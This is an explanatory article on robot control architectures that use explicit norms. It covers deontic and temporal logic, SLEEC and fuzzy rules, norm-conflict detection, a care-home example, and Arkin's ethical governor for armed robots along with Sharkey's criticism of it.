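# Robot architectures that use norms to choose actions

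## How a robot chooses actions and where norms can enter

A robot's control architecture is the set of connected programs that turn sensor readings and commands into movement. Researchers in robotics, machine ethics and multi-agent systems have built architectures that also use norms. A norm is a rule of a community or authority under which an action or state is obligatory, permitted or forbidden in a given context. Context means the circumstances that determine which norms apply, such as place, people present or role. Examples of norms are a hospital's visiting hours and the rule that other drivers make way for an ambulance. Norms constrain or shape action selection, the process by which a robot chooses its next action from its sensor readings, knowledge and goals. The designs differ most in where in the architecture the norms act, which depends on how engineers divide up control tasks.

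### From a command to a movement

*On Three-Layer Architectures* (Gat, 1998) recounts that until the mid-1980s most AI researchers built mobile robots to repeat a loop of sensing their surroundings, computing a plan and carrying it out. Planning took so long that the world could change before the plan was ready, and one unexpected outcome left the robot executing later steps in the wrong circumstances. Rodney Brooks responded by building robots that used layered reflexes instead of plans. They were quick, but there is no record that the most ambitious of them, a can-collecting robot named Herbert, ever finished its task without a fault. At least three groups then developed a similar compromise, more or less independently, with a fast feedback controller at the bottom, a slow planner at the top, and a sequencer between them that selects which behaviour the controller runs.

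Vanderelst and Winfield (2016), in *An architecture for ethical robots*, describe the layers by what each one produces (goals, tasks or motor actions). In their example, a receptionist hands the robot a package. The top layer sets the goal of delivering it to room 221. The middle layer breaks that goal into tasks such as following the corridor and opening the door. The bottom layer turns "open the door" into raising the arm to the doorknob and rotating the wrist joint.

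artint.info's *Hierarchical Control*, a section of an online textbook, fills in the corridor part with a wheeled delivery robot that has no map and a single touch sensor shaped like a whisker. The top layer holds the list of places still to visit, looks up the coordinates of the next one and passes them down with a limit of 200 steps. The layer below steers towards those coordinates, turns left whenever the whisker touches something, and reports when it has arrived or run out of steps. Only the top layer has the names of the rooms; everything beneath it works with coordinates. A rule about bedrooms would have nothing to attach to further down.

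In Gat's explanation of the three layers, the controller should keep as little memory as possible, the sequencer remembers the past, and the planner predicts the future. A permission given ten minutes ago is a fact about the past, and meeting a deadline requires prediction, so neither fits easily into the bottom layer, the controller, however fast it reacts.

Current humanoids have a similar division, but neural networks replace much of the hand-written code. In Figure's *Introducing Helix 02*, the slowest network interprets scenes and language, a faster one sets targets for the joints 200 times a second, and a third handles balance and contact 1,000 times a second. The slow network passes its goals down as arrays of numbers, which give a rule-checking program little it can interpret. Huh, Gu and colleagues (2026) removed the middle network in *HomeBody*. Their vision-language model, which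 is trained on images and text, calls named skills such as "navigate", "pick" and "open drawer" on a Unitree G1 humanoid. In one demonstration, the robot fetched a person's medicine from a drawer that was out of view at the start. The team chose this design to avoid further training, but it also gives each step a name and a target that a rule could be written about.

### Obligatory, permitted, forbidden

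Deontic logic, the logic of obligation and permission, defines its basic terms from one another. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Deontic Logic* (2006) takes "obligatory" as the starting point, writes it OB, and derives the others, with ¬ standing for "not":

- p is permitted when its opposite is not obligatory: PE p = ¬OB ¬p
- p is forbidden (impermissible) when its opposite is obligatory: IM p = OB ¬p

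Forbidding a robot to enter a room is thus the same as obliging it to stay out. Anything neither obligatory nor forbidden is optional.

Under these definitions, permission is only the absence of a prohibition, but people also grant permission explicitly, as when "come in" lifts a standing ban on entering. *Reinforcement Learning Guided by Provable Normative Compliance* (2022) uses the term strong permission for an explicit permission that overrides a prohibition. *That's Mine! Learning Ownership Relations and Norms for Robots* (2018) uses a simpler scheme in which every rule forbids something, such as throwing away an object that somebody owns, and the robot may do whatever no rule forbids. Norms can also have time limits. In *Practical Reasoning with Norms for Autonomous Software Agents (Full Edition)* (2017), performing one action can oblige the agent to perform another within a set number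 of time units, or prohibit it from doing so for that long.

The traditional scheme also assumes that nothing is both obligatory and forbidden, but this may not hold when the rules come from several people. A norm conflict occurs when complying with one norm means violating another, and several of the designs exist largely to handle such conflicts.

An agent can break a norm, unlike a physical limit. *Bringing AI to Autonomous Systems* (Sifakis, 2026) contrasts a road blocked by concrete barriers, which no vehicle can get through, with a traffic light, which a driver can ignore at the risk of a penalty.

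### How a norm differs from a safety feature

A robot can avoid collisions using a program that doesn't represent people, prohibitions or exceptions, though its behaviour can look like obedience to a rule against hitting people. The textbook's delivery robot uses a single conditional instruction to steer left if its whisker sensor is on. Gat lists moving to a destination while avoiding collisions among the classic behaviours of the bottom layer.

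In Philosophy Now's *Four Kinds of Ethical Robots*, James Moor calls a machine with safeguards of this sort an implicit ethical agent, because its hardware or programming gives it a kind of built-in virtue. An explicit ethical agent identifies and processes ethical information about a situation, then uses it to work out what it should do. An explicit norm is data that the action-selection program reads. It specifies what is obligatory, permitted or forbidden in a given context, and somebody can change it without rewriting the code that moves the arm.

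Whether a rule is a goal or an explicit norm depends on the form in which the program holds it, not on what the rule is about. Sifakis treats "never collide" as a standing goal that a car must maintain while it drives to its destination. *Norm Conflict Resolution in Stochastic Domains* (2017) includes a safety norm among the explicit norms of a vacuum-cleaning robot, along with a duty, a moral norm and a social norm.

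One way to tell an explicit norm from a built-in safeguard is to change the context and see how the robot responds. Engineers could keep a robot out of a bedroom by marking the doorway on its map as a solid wall, but it would then stay out even when the occupant called it in. A robot with an explicit norm could enter once it had recorded the permission, and engineers could see in its log which rule had kept it outside until then. However, no mistake in reasoning about permissions would get a robot through the false wall, so a built-in safeguard may well be the better choice for hazards without legitimate exceptions.

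### An invented example: the care-home robot

The following case is invented. A care assistant tells a robot to fetch a cup from a resident's bedroom. The robot is subject to three norms:

- it must not enter a bedroom without permission;
- it must obey staff;
- it must deliver medicine on time.

If the resident says "come in" and no medicine is due, the robot can follow all the norms. If nobody answers the door, obeying the assistant means breaking the bedroom rule. If another resident's tablets are due in ten minutes and fetching the cup takes fifteen, going straight for the cup makes the medicine late.

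### Where a norm can act

Norms can first affect the robot's choice of action when the assistant gives the command. DIARC (Distributed Integrated Affect Reflection Cognition), a robot architecture developed by Matthias Scheutz's group, now at Tufts University, can refuse a command at this stage. Checking the command now lets the robot object while the assistant is still present to explain, grant permission or withdraw the order. However, the check can't account for facts that nobody yet knows, such as whether the resident will answer the door, and it doesn't cover goals that no one commanded.

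The robot next chooses among its goals, which may include fetching a cup, delivering tablets and charging its battery. In Sifakis's architecture, a module that manages the robot's own condition identifies which goals are feasible and permitted by the norms, then selects the one that offers the most benefit. Norms at this point can put the tablets ahead of the cup, or create a goal that no person requested, but they don't cover how the robot pursues a goal. They would not rule out fetching a cup, which is harmless as a goal, even though walking through the door to get it is a problem.

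A planner that considers norms while it searches for a sequence of actions can put knocking on the door before entering, schedule the tablets first, or have the robot ask the assistant to bring the cup out. This lets the robot find a compliant way to do the job, but the plan doesn't account for changes that occur after it is complete. Planning also takes time, which was the old complaint against robots that planned everything.

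The last opportunity to apply norms comes just before the robot moves, when a separate component, such as Ronald Arkin's ethical governor, can inspect the proposed action and block it. This late check can stop a forbidden action whichever part of the controller proposed it, but it can't add a good action that no part proposed. For example, it could stop the robot at the bedroom door but couldn't send it to deliver the tablets. Bremner, Dennis and colleagues object in *On Proactive, Transparent and Verifiable Ethical Reasoning for Robots* that layers that only moderate can evaluate only the behaviours that arise in the controller's normal operation.

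Builders can combine these points or move them. Vanderelst and Winfield note that a checking layer could examine goals and tasks as well as motor actions by using a model of the controller to predict which movements a goal would lead to. Bremner and colleagues put their layer between tasks and actions because that level of description best suited their rules.

Researchers disagree about whether norms belong in a separate layer. In *Enabling Basic Normative HRI in a Cognitive Robotic Architecture*, Sarathy, Wilson and colleagues (2016) argue that robots working with people need norms throughout the architecture, because people use norms when they perceive a situation, decide, act and talk about what they did. In their proposal for a kitchen helper, a check precedes every action. Bremner and colleagues value a separate layer because engineers can verify it independently of the rest of the controller.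 Both arguments seem sound, but they favor opposite designs, since spreading the norms more widely means engineers must examine more of the robot to test them.

Perception limits all of these checks. Charisi, Dennis and colleagues (2017) point out in *Towards Moral Autonomous Systems* that rule-based reasoning needs discrete statements, whereas sensors deliver continuous values, and that there are many ways to convert the values into statements. Someone has to decide, for example, how far past the door frame counts as "in the bedroom", and whether a nod counts as permission.

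### BDI agents, temporal logic and Markov decision processes

A BDI agent is a program that chooses actions from explicit beliefs, desires and intentions. As Bremner and colleagues describe them, beliefs are the agent's information about its environment, which may be wrong; desires are its long-term goals; and intentions are the goals it is actively pursuing. In each cycle, the program updates its beliefs from the sensors, removes goals it has already achieved, selects a rule whose conditions match its current beliefs and goals, and executes that rule. In the care home, the goal of having the cup and the belief that the bedroom door is shut might match a rule for knocking. On the next cycle, the belief that the resident has said "come in" would match a rule for entering. When several rules match, Bremner and colleagues' Python version takes the first one on the list, so the order of the list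 sets their priority.

In a normative BDI agent, norms also affect which goals and plans the agent chooses, without necessarily ruling any out. *What if Pinocchio Were a Reinforcement Learning Agent* (2026) describes Kollingbaum and Norman's NoA architecture, which labels forbidden actions but keeps them available so that the agent can deliberately violate a norm when norms conflict.

Temporal logic is a formal language for statements about time. Its formulas are true or false of a whole run, meaning the sequence of states that a system passes through. With G for "always", F for "eventually" and an arrow for "if … then", two of the care-home norms become:

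- G (in_bedroom → permission)
- G (medicine_due → F medicine_delivered)

The bedroom formula is false of any run in which the robot is in a bedroom without permission, even for a moment. The medicine formula is too weak because "eventually" sets no deadline. A delivery next week would satisfy it, so a builder has to add a time limit. Formulas of this kind are also used in model checking, where a computer tests whether a stated property holds in every possible run of a program or model.

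A Markov decision process adds chance to the model, which consists of states, the actions available in each state, and the probability that taking an action in a state leads to each possible next state. These probabilities depend only on the current state and action, so if an earlier permission should affect the robot's choice, the description of the current state must include it. A policy assigns an action to every state. In the usual version, each step also earns a numerical reward, and the best policy has the highest expected total reward.

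Suppose a robot knocks on a bedroom door to fetch a cup and gets no answer. Fetching the cup is worth 10, and entering uninvited carries a penalty of 5. Going in yields 10 − 5 = 5 and leaving yields 0, so the robot goes in. It would stay out only if the penalty exceeded 10. *Norm Conflict Resolution in Stochastic Domains* starts from a method that doesn't require setting a penalty. The method expresses the norms as temporal-logic formulas and computes a policy that maximises the probability of satisfying all of them.

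## Writing norms a robot can apply

A planner or a checking layer can use a care home's norms only after someone has turned policies, laws and habits into conditions that a program can test. Most of this work comes before anyone picks a formal language.

### Finding the norms and their context

*From Pluralistic Normative Principles to Autonomous-Agent Rules* (Townsend, Paterson and colleagues, 2022) describes how users, carers, lawyers, ethicists and engineers could write rules for a robot that helps people dress at home. The group lists the principles at stake, such as autonomy and privacy, and picks a concrete proxy for each that the robot can act on, such as the user's assent for autonomy. The engineers list the robot's capabilities, and the group matches the proxies to them. For example, voice recognition can detect assent, and a link to the home automation system can close the curtains.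 The group turns these matches into preliminary rules, one of which has the robot open the curtains whenever the user tells it to.

The rule to open the curtains on request respects the user's autonomy but would expose someone who is half dressed. The group therefore decides which principle matters more in that situation and adds a defeater, an exception that switches the rule off or changes the response. With this exception, the robot opens the curtains on request unless the user is undressed, in which case it leaves them shut and explains why. An exception can raise new concerns, so the group keeps revisiting the rule until nobody objects. Townsend and colleagues don't rank the principles in advance because they think each one's importance depends on the situation. That seems right for curtains, but it means the group has to settle every conflict between principles separately.

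The group must also state when each norm applies. In *Detection and Resolution of Normative Conflicts in Multi-agent Systems*, Santos, Zahn and colleagues surveyed how researchers write norms for software agents and found no agreed format. A norm always has a status (obligatory, permitted or forbidden), a behaviour and somebody it applies to. Some formats add a context, or conditions that switch the norm on and off. Leaving out the context is risky because the norm then applies everywhere. For example, a robot given a rule to knock before entering, meant for bedrooms, would also knock before entering the kitchen.

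A norm's context has to consist of things the robot can register. In *Social, Legal, Ethical, Empathetic and Cultural Norm Operationalisation for AI Agents*, Calinescu, Cavalcanti and colleagues (2026) apply this to a mobile robot with an arm. The robot helps a person with mild impairments to cook and calls for help if the person falls. They separate events, such as a smoke alarm going off, from measures, which are values the robot can look up when it needs them, such as whether the user is busy. If a rule depends on a measure the robot lacks, the team adds the capability or changes the rule. If neither works, Calinescu and colleagues would cancel the robot, which they consider a good result.

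### One norm in four forms

The care-home robot must not enter a bedroom without permission. The simplest way to write this is a context-action rule, which pairs a situation with something to do or avoid:

- IF the next action is entering a bedroom AND there is no permission THEN block the action

Anyone can read this rule, and a program can check it almost instantly, but it would keep the robot away from a resident who has collapsed. Each exception adds a condition to the rule, and the rule soon becomes hard to read.

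A defeasible rule keeps the exceptions apart from the general norm:

- Normally, do not enter a bedroom.
- Exception: the resident has given permission.
- Exception: the resident has fallen and does not respond.

Staff can add a line to the rule without changing the others, and the robot can drop an earlier conclusion when it learns something new. But the rule needs priorities for when its lines conflict. If a nurse adds that nobody may enter a room under quarantine, someone has to decide whether a resident's "come in" still lets the robot enter.

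In temporal logic, the norm was G (in_bedroom → permission), with G for "always". That formula has a flaw that shows up when a resident changes their mind. If the resident says "please leave" while the robot is standing by the bed, the formula is false immediately, because no robot can get out of the door in zero seconds. Two formulas work better, where ∨ stands for "or" and F≤1 for "within one minute":

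- G (enter_bedroom → (permission ∨ emergency))
- G (permission_withdrawn → F≤1 ¬in_bedroom)

This form specifies order and timing exactly, and it suits model checking. But it doesn't distinguish degrees of violation, so a two-second intrusion counts the same as an hour-long one.

A fuzzy rule replaces true and false with degrees between 0 and 1. A clear "come in" might count as permission to degree 1, a nod 0.7, a mumble 0.3 and silence 0:

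- IF permission ≥ 0.6 THEN the robot may enter

The rule can handle a mumble, which the other three forms have to treat as a plain yes or no. But somebody has to invent the numbers, as in this example, and the threshold still makes the robot treat nearly equal values, such as 0.59 and 0.61, differently.

### SLEEC rules

Townsend and colleagues call their rules SLEEC rules, for social, legal, ethical, empathetic and cultural. Calinescu and colleagues write them in a small language with four main keywords. "When" introduces the event that triggers the rule, "then" the response, "within" a deadline and "unless" an exception. An exception can have its own response, and if several exceptions hold, the last one written determines what the system does. The language combines the exceptions of defeasible rules with some of the timing constraints of temporal logic. According to *Runtime Enforcement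 for Operationalizing Ethics in Autonomous Systems* (2026), such rules cover how a system responds to conditions it meets while running, and other parts of the design set its overall objectives.

Non-engineers can read these sentences, and programs can reason with them. *Social, Legal, Ethical, Empathetic, and Cultural Rules* (2023) gives the sentences a precise logical form for use with SAT solvers, which search for a way to make a set of logical conditions all true at once.

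Two of the rules that Calinescu and colleagues wrote for their robot show how easily a short list goes wrong:

- When the smoke alarm sounds, call emergency support within 2 minutes.
- When a person is on the floor, call emergency support within 4 minutes, unless the person does not assent, in which case do not call for 4 minutes.

If someone falls and refuses help, and the smoke alarm sounds one minute later, the smoke rule requires a call by minute three, but the fall rule forbids any call until minute four. Calinescu and colleagues suggest cutting the ban to one minute, which always leaves the robot time to call about the smoke. However, the robot then has to respect a conscious person's refusal for only a minute. Giving the smoke rule priority would avoid this, and they describe using such a priority while the robot is running.

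The fall rule also lacks an exception. An unconscious person can't assent, so the robot is not allowed to call for help when the person needs it most. In the repaired rule, the ban applies only if the person is responsive and does not assent. The robot therefore needs a new way to check responsiveness, such as asking "Are you okay?" and detecting whether the person reacts.

Calinescu and colleagues describe two checking tools. One compares rules in pairs and can find the smoke conflict. The other examines the whole set of rules and can find the missing exception, because its input includes a list of things the robot must remain able to do. Somebody still has to think of the unconscious person and add that case to the list. Townsend and colleagues argue that a rule that included every possible exception would be too long to use, and Calinescu and colleagues leave open how a team can tell when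 it has included enough.

### Degrees of dress and distress

Assadi and Inverardi (2026), in *Fuzzy Representation of Norms*, rework the curtain rule with one more exception, which has the robot open the curtains if an undressed user is highly distressed. They replace "unless", which logicians interpret in different ways, with explicit steps: if the user is dressed, open the curtains; otherwise, if the user is not highly distressed, keep them shut; otherwise, open them.

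"Dressed" and "highly distressed" are still vague, so Assadi and Inverardi turn both into numbers. The user gives each kind of garment a value. In their example, a top counts as 0.4, trousers or a skirt as 0.5 and a dress as 1, and the user sets the threshold for being dressed at 0.8. A top and trousers come to 0.9, which is enough, while one sock and a hat come to only 0.23. Each kind of garment counts only once, so more socks don't raise the total.

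For distress, the program uses the person's age, blood pressure, heart rate and temperature. Each reading fits labels such as "medium" or "high" to some degree. A table of rules assigns a distress level to each combination of labels: 0.2 for low, 0.5 for medium and 0.8 for high. The weight w of a rule is the smallest of its four degrees of fit, and the distress score D is the weighted average:

D = Σ (level × w) / Σ w

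In the worked example, the distress score D is 0.635, above the threshold of 0.6, so the robot would open the curtains even if the user were undressed. Assadi and Inverardi interpret this score as high distress, but the formula makes that debatable. If only the medium and high rules apply, weights of 0.55 for medium and 0.45 for high give 0.635 (0.5 × 0.55 + 0.8 × 0.45). The robot would then expose the user even though the readings were slightly closer to medium distress than to high.

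The table also takes a lot of work to fill in, because four readings with three labels each make 81 combinations, and somebody has to choose a distress level for every one. Assadi and Inverardi illustrate the method with calculations but report no trial on a robot, so we don't know whether the score would match what a carer sees. It might not, since a fast heartbeat can come from climbing the stairs as well as from distress.

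### Finding conflicts

Olson, Salas-Damian and Forbus (2026), in *Reasoning and Planning with Dynamically Changing Norms*, classify norm conflicts by comparing the behaviours that two norms cover in a context where both apply. In the care home, the three types could look like this:

- **Direct conflict:** the behaviours are the same. The manager orders the robot to enter room 12 at noon, and the resident forbids it to enter room 12 at noon.
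- **Indirect conflict:** one behaviour entails the other. The robot must vacuum a bedroom that it must not enter.
- **Intersecting conflict:** the behaviours overlap, but neither entails the other. The robot must hand residents their post and must not wake anyone. Most deliveries wake nobody, but one to a sleeping resident might.

A program can find a direct conflict by comparing the two norms as written. To detect the conflict in the vacuuming case, it also needs the fact that vacuuming a room involves entering it. Santos and colleagues write this type of conflict as O q and F p with q → p, meaning that q is obligatory, p is forbidden, and doing q involves doing p.

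If one norm permits entry and another forbids it, the robot can satisfy both by staying out, because it doesn't have to use a permission. But two obligations can conflict even without a prohibition, as when the cup and the tablets are due at the same time. *Operationalizing Human Values in the Requirements Engineering Process of Ethics-Aware Autonomous Systems* (2026) describes a particularly bad case, the vacuous conflict, in which triggering one rule always leads to violating another.

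All the detection methods in Santos and colleagues' survey compare two norms at a time, so they can miss a conflict among three. Suppose three residents each need tablets within ten minutes and each delivery takes four. The robot can make any two deliveries in time, so every pair of norms passes the check, but all three take twelve minutes and one resident gets their tablets late.

Designers can look for conflicts in their own rules before the robot starts work. When people add norms later, the robot has to check for conflicts as it runs, and it needs a policy for deciding which norm wins. In Olson and colleagues' system, a later ban cancels an earlier permission if it covers everything the permission did. A narrower ban only makes an exception, whichever came first, so a person can allow the system to share their medical records but forbid it to tell their husband about their prescriptions.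 Where a permission and a ban only partly overlap, the ban wins in the overlap. Designers also choose what happens when nobody has stated a norm. By default, Olson and colleagues would forbid sensitive acts, such as sharing personal information, and allow simple ones, such as walking.

### After a norm has been broken

Robots make mistakes, and some conflicts leave no compliant option, so a rule set also needs norms for what to do after a violation. Logicians call these contrary-to-duty obligations. For example, if the robot has entered a bedroom without permission, it must leave and tell the staff. Doing so doesn't undo the violation, whereas a robot that enters under an exception, such as to help someone who has fallen, hasn't broken the norm at all.

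The ordinary "if … then" of classical logic is a poor way to write a duty such as "if the robot enters uninvited, it must leave". Such a statement is true whenever its "if" part is false, so as long as the robot stays out, "if the robot enters uninvited, it must stay all night" is also true. *A Simple Doxastic Deontic Logic for Norm-Guided Decision Making* (Engesser and Ciabattoni, 2026) avoids this problem by having the designer state each conditional norm explicitly. The program derives an actual obligation only when the condition holds.

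Once the robot has entered the bedroom without permission or an emergency, nothing it does next can make the temporal formula G (enter_bedroom → (permission ∨ emergency)) true of that run. A planner with that formula as its only goal would therefore have no reason to leave. Engesser and Ciabattoni give every norm a weight, so that breaking both duties carries a larger penalty than breaking the original one alone, and the robot still has a reason to leave.

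### Who supplies the norms

A group of designers, lawyers and users can consider principles, laws and the robot's hardware together, but the work is slow and the members may not agree. Townsend and colleagues present their dressing robot as a proof of concept. The tools Calinescu and colleagues describe can detect contradictions between rules, but not whether residents would accept the rules.

In *GenEth*, Anderson and Anderson (2014) use a program to generalise from ethicists' verdicts on particular cases. Their main example is a car that may take control from its driver. Each possible action gets a score for each duty, such as staying in the lane or respecting the driver's autonomy. The program then subtracts the worse action's scores from the better action's scores.

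In one case, the driver keeps drifting out of the lane with nothing ahead. The ethicist prefers that the car take control, which is better by 2 on lane-keeping and worse by 2 on autonomy. In another, the driver moves into a clear lane to avoid an object. Here the ethicist prefers to leave the driver alone, which is equal on lane-keeping and better by 2 on autonomy. The program looks for minimum differences that fit every verdict and exclude its reverse, using a learning method called inductive logic programming. From these two cases, it learns to prefer action A to action B if:

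(Δlane ≥ −1 and Δautonomy ≥ −1) or Δlane ≥ 1

where Δ is A's score minus B's. The result is easy to inspect, and engineers can trace a choice back to the cases behind it. If two cases have identical scores but opposite verdicts, the program detects the contradiction, and the ethicist has to add a missing feature or use a finer scale.

Gaps between the cases are harder to notice. After four cases, the learned principle ranks one action above another if it is better by at least 1 on either lane-keeping or preventing a collision. If a driver swerves out of the lane to miss a child, steering back is better for lane-keeping and swerving is better for preventing a collision, so the principle ranks each action above the other. The program would adjust if an ethicist entered this case, but the ethicist would have to think of it first.

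Anderson and Anderson checked their principles with what they call an Ethical Turing Test, which compares the system's judgments with those of ethicists. The ethicists agreed with the system on 123 of 140 questions, or about 88%. *Practical Challenges in Explicit Ethical Machine Reasoning* (Dennis and Fisher, 2018) describes a later version connected to a simulator for Nao robots. It chose among six actions, including charging itself, reminding a patient to take medication and notifying an overseer. Anderson and Anderson hold that machines shouldn't make decisions on which ethicists genuinely disagree. A care robot can't always follow that advice, because doing nothing is also a decision.

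People can also directly teach an agent the norms that protect them. Olson and colleagues built SocialBot, a chat agent that answers questions about what its users like. A user types a sentence such as "Do not share my preferences about drinks with Socrates", and the program stores it as a context, a behaviour and a status. Before answering a question, it checks whether the person concerned would currently permit the answer. In one test dialogue, the user adds that SocialBot may share preferences about juice. Socrates then asks what the user likes, and SocialBot declines to say, because juice is a drink and the ban overrides the permission where the two overlap.

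SocialBot gave the right reply in all 1,536 test dialogues, which Olson and colleagues constructed to cover every combination of conflict in their scheme. This is good evidence that the program carries out its conflict rules correctly, but weaker evidence about how it would handle real conversation, because the dialogues were synthetic and involved only one kind of action. SocialBot considers one person's norms at a time, so it couldn't settle a dispute between a resident and a nurse. It also treats "you must share this" as only permission to share, which would not be enough for a duty to deliver tablets.

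Language models can greatly speed up the first draft of a robot's rules. In *Principles2Plan* (Zhong, Song and Pagnucco, 2025), a user supplies a planning problem and principles such as beneficence, and a language model proposes rules with a justification for each. The user edits the rules and rates the importance of their good and bad features from 1 to 5. The model turns the result into code, which the user checks before a conventional planner runs it. The program then shows the new plan beside one made without the ethical rules.

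Zhong and colleagues report results for the underlying method using the model DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-70B. The generated rules scored 0.82 for similarity on Sentence-BERT, a program that compares the meanings of sentences, and code generation succeeded 82.2% of the time. Similarity is a weak test for norms, because leaving out the word "not" barely changes a sentence but reverses the rule. Human review is therefore essential, but the reviewer needs to read planning code, which Zhong and colleagues acknowledge the domain experts they have in mind probably can't do.

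### Vague words and missing sensors

All four sources can produce a rule such as "do not enter when the resident wants to be private", but a program can't test for "private" until someone defines it. Townsend and colleagues divide privacy into keeping the user out of view and protecting personal data, and they accept that rules capture only some of what the word means. Neither category covers a resident who is fully dressed but crying, praying or on the phone. Fuzzy degrees suit a word like "dressed", which can be more or less true, but they wouldn't solve this problem because "private" covers several different situations.

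A robot may be unable to detect even a well-defined context. Engesser and Ciabattoni give the example of a car that should move right for an ambulance unless a cyclist is there. They distinguish a ban that applies when the car believes there is a cyclist from one that applies when it can't rule a cyclist out. If the sensor data is inconclusive, only the second, more cautious ban stops the car from moving right.

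The cautious wording works for the bedroom door. A robot in the corridor can't rule out that the resident is undressed, so it has to knock. The same wording doesn't work for emergencies, because a robot told to call for help whenever it can't rule out a fall would keep calling about every closed door. For each norm, the designer has to decide whether it is worse for the robot to act needlessly or to fail to act when it should.

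Permission also has a duration, which no sensor measures. Calinescu and colleagues point out that consent can last for days or weeks, while a robot senses and decides in fractions of a second. Someone has to decide whether "come in" at breakfast still counts as permission at lunch. Demonstrations often avoid such questions. Dennis and Fisher found that the case studies for several ethical reasoning systems used very simple sensing or gave the program its facts directly.

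## Blocking forbidden actions before they are carried out

Once a norm has a form that a program can test, an ethical governor can check each action just before the robot carries it out, without changes to the robot's controller. Ronald Arkin, a roboticist at the Georgia Institute of Technology, designed the best-known governor for armed military robots, and in 2009 his group had a prototype running in simulation. Arkin, Ulam and Wagner trace the name to the device that kept steam engines running within safe bounds in *Moral Decision-making in Autonomous Systems*. The research tests Arkin's hypothesis that autonomous systems could eventually behave more humanely in war than human soldiers do.

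### From sensor data to a verdict

The governor sits between the controller and the parts of the robot that act. It considers an attack only if somebody has authorised lethal force and accepted responsibility for it. When the controller proposes one, the program goes through five steps:

1. It turns sensor readings, map data and mission details into logical assertions, such as "the target is inside the permitted zone" or "the target is close to a medical facility".
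2. It checks that the certainty of the target's identification reaches a threshold, which people set before the mission.
3. It tests every active prohibition against the assertions. All of them must come out false.
4. It tests the active obligations. At least one must come out true.
5. It searches for the way of attacking that does the least unintended harm, and compares that harm with the importance of the target.

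Failure at any step blocks the attack, and the robot continues its mission. If a prohibition or the lack of an obligation caused the block, the governor reports the reason so the robot's planner or a human commander can look for an alternative. If the target has surrendered or is wounded, the program tells friendly forces to take a prisoner.

Each prohibition or obligation is a record with a description for human readers, a switch that makes it active or inactive, and a condition for the program to test. The condition in the record that protects cultural property is that the robot has identified the target and the target is close to a cultural landmark. The design keeps the laws of war in a long-term store and requires special "two-key" permission to change them. It keeps rules for a particular mission in a short-term store.

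The fourth step makes the governor stricter than ordinary deontic logic, because it blocks any attack that no rule requires, even if no rule forbids it. The laws of war and the rules of engagement are quite clear about what they forbid and require, so Arkin and colleagues could use fairly simple logic. They expect health care to need deontic logic.

The last step uses two ratings. Military necessity, from 1 to 5, expresses how much the target matters to the mission. Collateral damage is unintended harm to civilians and their property. Arkin's group combined them in this table:

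| Military necessity | No collateral damage | Low | Medium | High |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Allowed | Forbidden | Forbidden | Forbidden |
| 2 | Allowed | Allowed | Forbidden | Forbidden |
| 3 | Allowed | Allowed | Allowed | Forbidden |
| 4 | Allowed | Allowed | Allowed | Forbidden |
| 5 | Allowed | Allowed | Allowed | Allowed |

### Two simulated attacks

Arkin's group tested the prototype on an uncrewed aircraft in MissionLab, a robot simulator. The aircraft patrolled a fixed route and could attack only inside marked zones. Its targets were small enemy units with a necessity rating of 2.

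In one scenario, loosely based on a real event, the aircraft finds enemy soldiers gathered at a funeral in a cemetery. The soldiers are inside a permitted zone, and the controller orders an attack. The program records that the target is close to a cultural landmark, so the prohibition on attacking cultural property applies. The governor blocks the attack at the third step, so it does not assess how many people might die.

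The verdict depended on an earlier decision to count cemeteries as cultural landmarks. The written rule mentions historic monuments and buildings for religion, art and science, but not cemeteries. It also protects the place rather than the funeral, so this prohibition would not have applied if the same soldiers had held the ceremony in an open field.

In the other scenario, an enemy convoy has stopped with a hospital to the west, a crowded block of flats to the north and a taxi to the south. No prohibition rules out attacking the convoy itself, and an obligation to attack enemy convoys applies, so the program moves on to the search. It discards any option that would damage the hospital, because a prohibition protects hospitals, and any option that would damage the flats, because the harm would be too great for a target of this importance. It finds no option that removes all danger to civilians,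 so the governor allows an attack that spares both buildings but could kill the people in the taxi.

In the same scene at necessity 1, the table allows no collateral damage, so the option that endangers the taxi fails. The program would try less destructive options and block the attack unless one of them left the taxi unharmed. The attack might fail even earlier, at the fourth step, because that step requires an obligation to attack, and the obligation to attack convoys depended on the level of necessity.

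The convoy, the taxi and the buildings are the same in both versions, but the lives of the people in the taxi depend on whether someone entered a necessity rating of 1 or 2 before the mission. At a rating of 5, the table would allow even severe damage to the flats, although the program would still choose the least harmful option it could find. Only the hospital is protected regardless of the rating.

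### Criticism and Arkin's replies

Arkin's group described the figures in the table as hypothetical. They set the controller to attack every enemy it identified so that the governor would have something to block, and they expected a real system's controller to be more restrained. The two scenarios show that the program can apply its rules as written, but not how often it would make mistakes, because the simulation assumed that the robot could recognise its targets accurately.

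Noel Sharkey disputes that assumption in *The evitability of autonomous robot warfare* (2012). He calls the governor a "back-end system" that depends entirely on information from other systems that nobody had yet built. The governor itself couldn't tell a combatant from a civilian. Sharkey thinks better cameras wouldn't be enough, because the law doesn't define a civilian in a way that a programmer could use. The 1949 Geneva Convention relies on common sense, and a 1977 protocol defines a civilian as someone who is not a combatant.

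The governor's prototype contained a program that evaluated logical conditions, so Sharkey overstates his case when he writes that the governor has no inference engine. But the program could only combine the assertions it received. If the perception system labelled a shepherd as a soldier, the program would produce the wrong result even though its logic was correct.

Arkin and colleagues concede that accurate target recognition was beyond the state of the art in most situations, but reply that machines could eventually do better than people because they process data faster, can have a wider range of sensors and can combine information from many viewpoints. This prediction is about perception, so it does not address Sharkey's other main objection, which is about proportionality.

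Sharkey distinguishes an easy proportionality problem from a hard one. The easy problem is reducing the harm from an attack that somebody has already decided on. He imagines an attack near a school with 200 children, where good software might reduce the number killed to fifty. The hard problem is deciding whether to attack at all, which means weighing civilian lives against an expected military advantage. Sharkey thinks only an accountable human commander should make that decision.

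The governor's search for the least harmful option addresses the easy problem. Its table answers the hard one, but the answer comes from the people who fill in the table and rate the target. In a sense this is what Sharkey wants, since humans make the judgement. However, they make it before anyone knows about the taxi, and a rating from 1 to 5 can't record what they would have thought if they had known.

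Sharkey also objects to words such as "ethical" and "humane" for machines, because they suggest abilities that the programs don't have. He compares the governor to a thermostat installed by court order in a care home whose owner has been letting residents freeze. Nobody would call the thermostat ethical for keeping the residents warm.

A companion program, the ethical adaptor, keeps a number called guilt, which rises when an attack does more damage than the governor predicted or when people criticise the robot's conduct. As the number rises, the adaptor withdraws the robot's most destructive options first. When the number reaches a set maximum, the adaptor forbids all force until people have reviewed the mission. Arkin and colleagues state that the robot feels nothing and that guilt is only the name of a variable.

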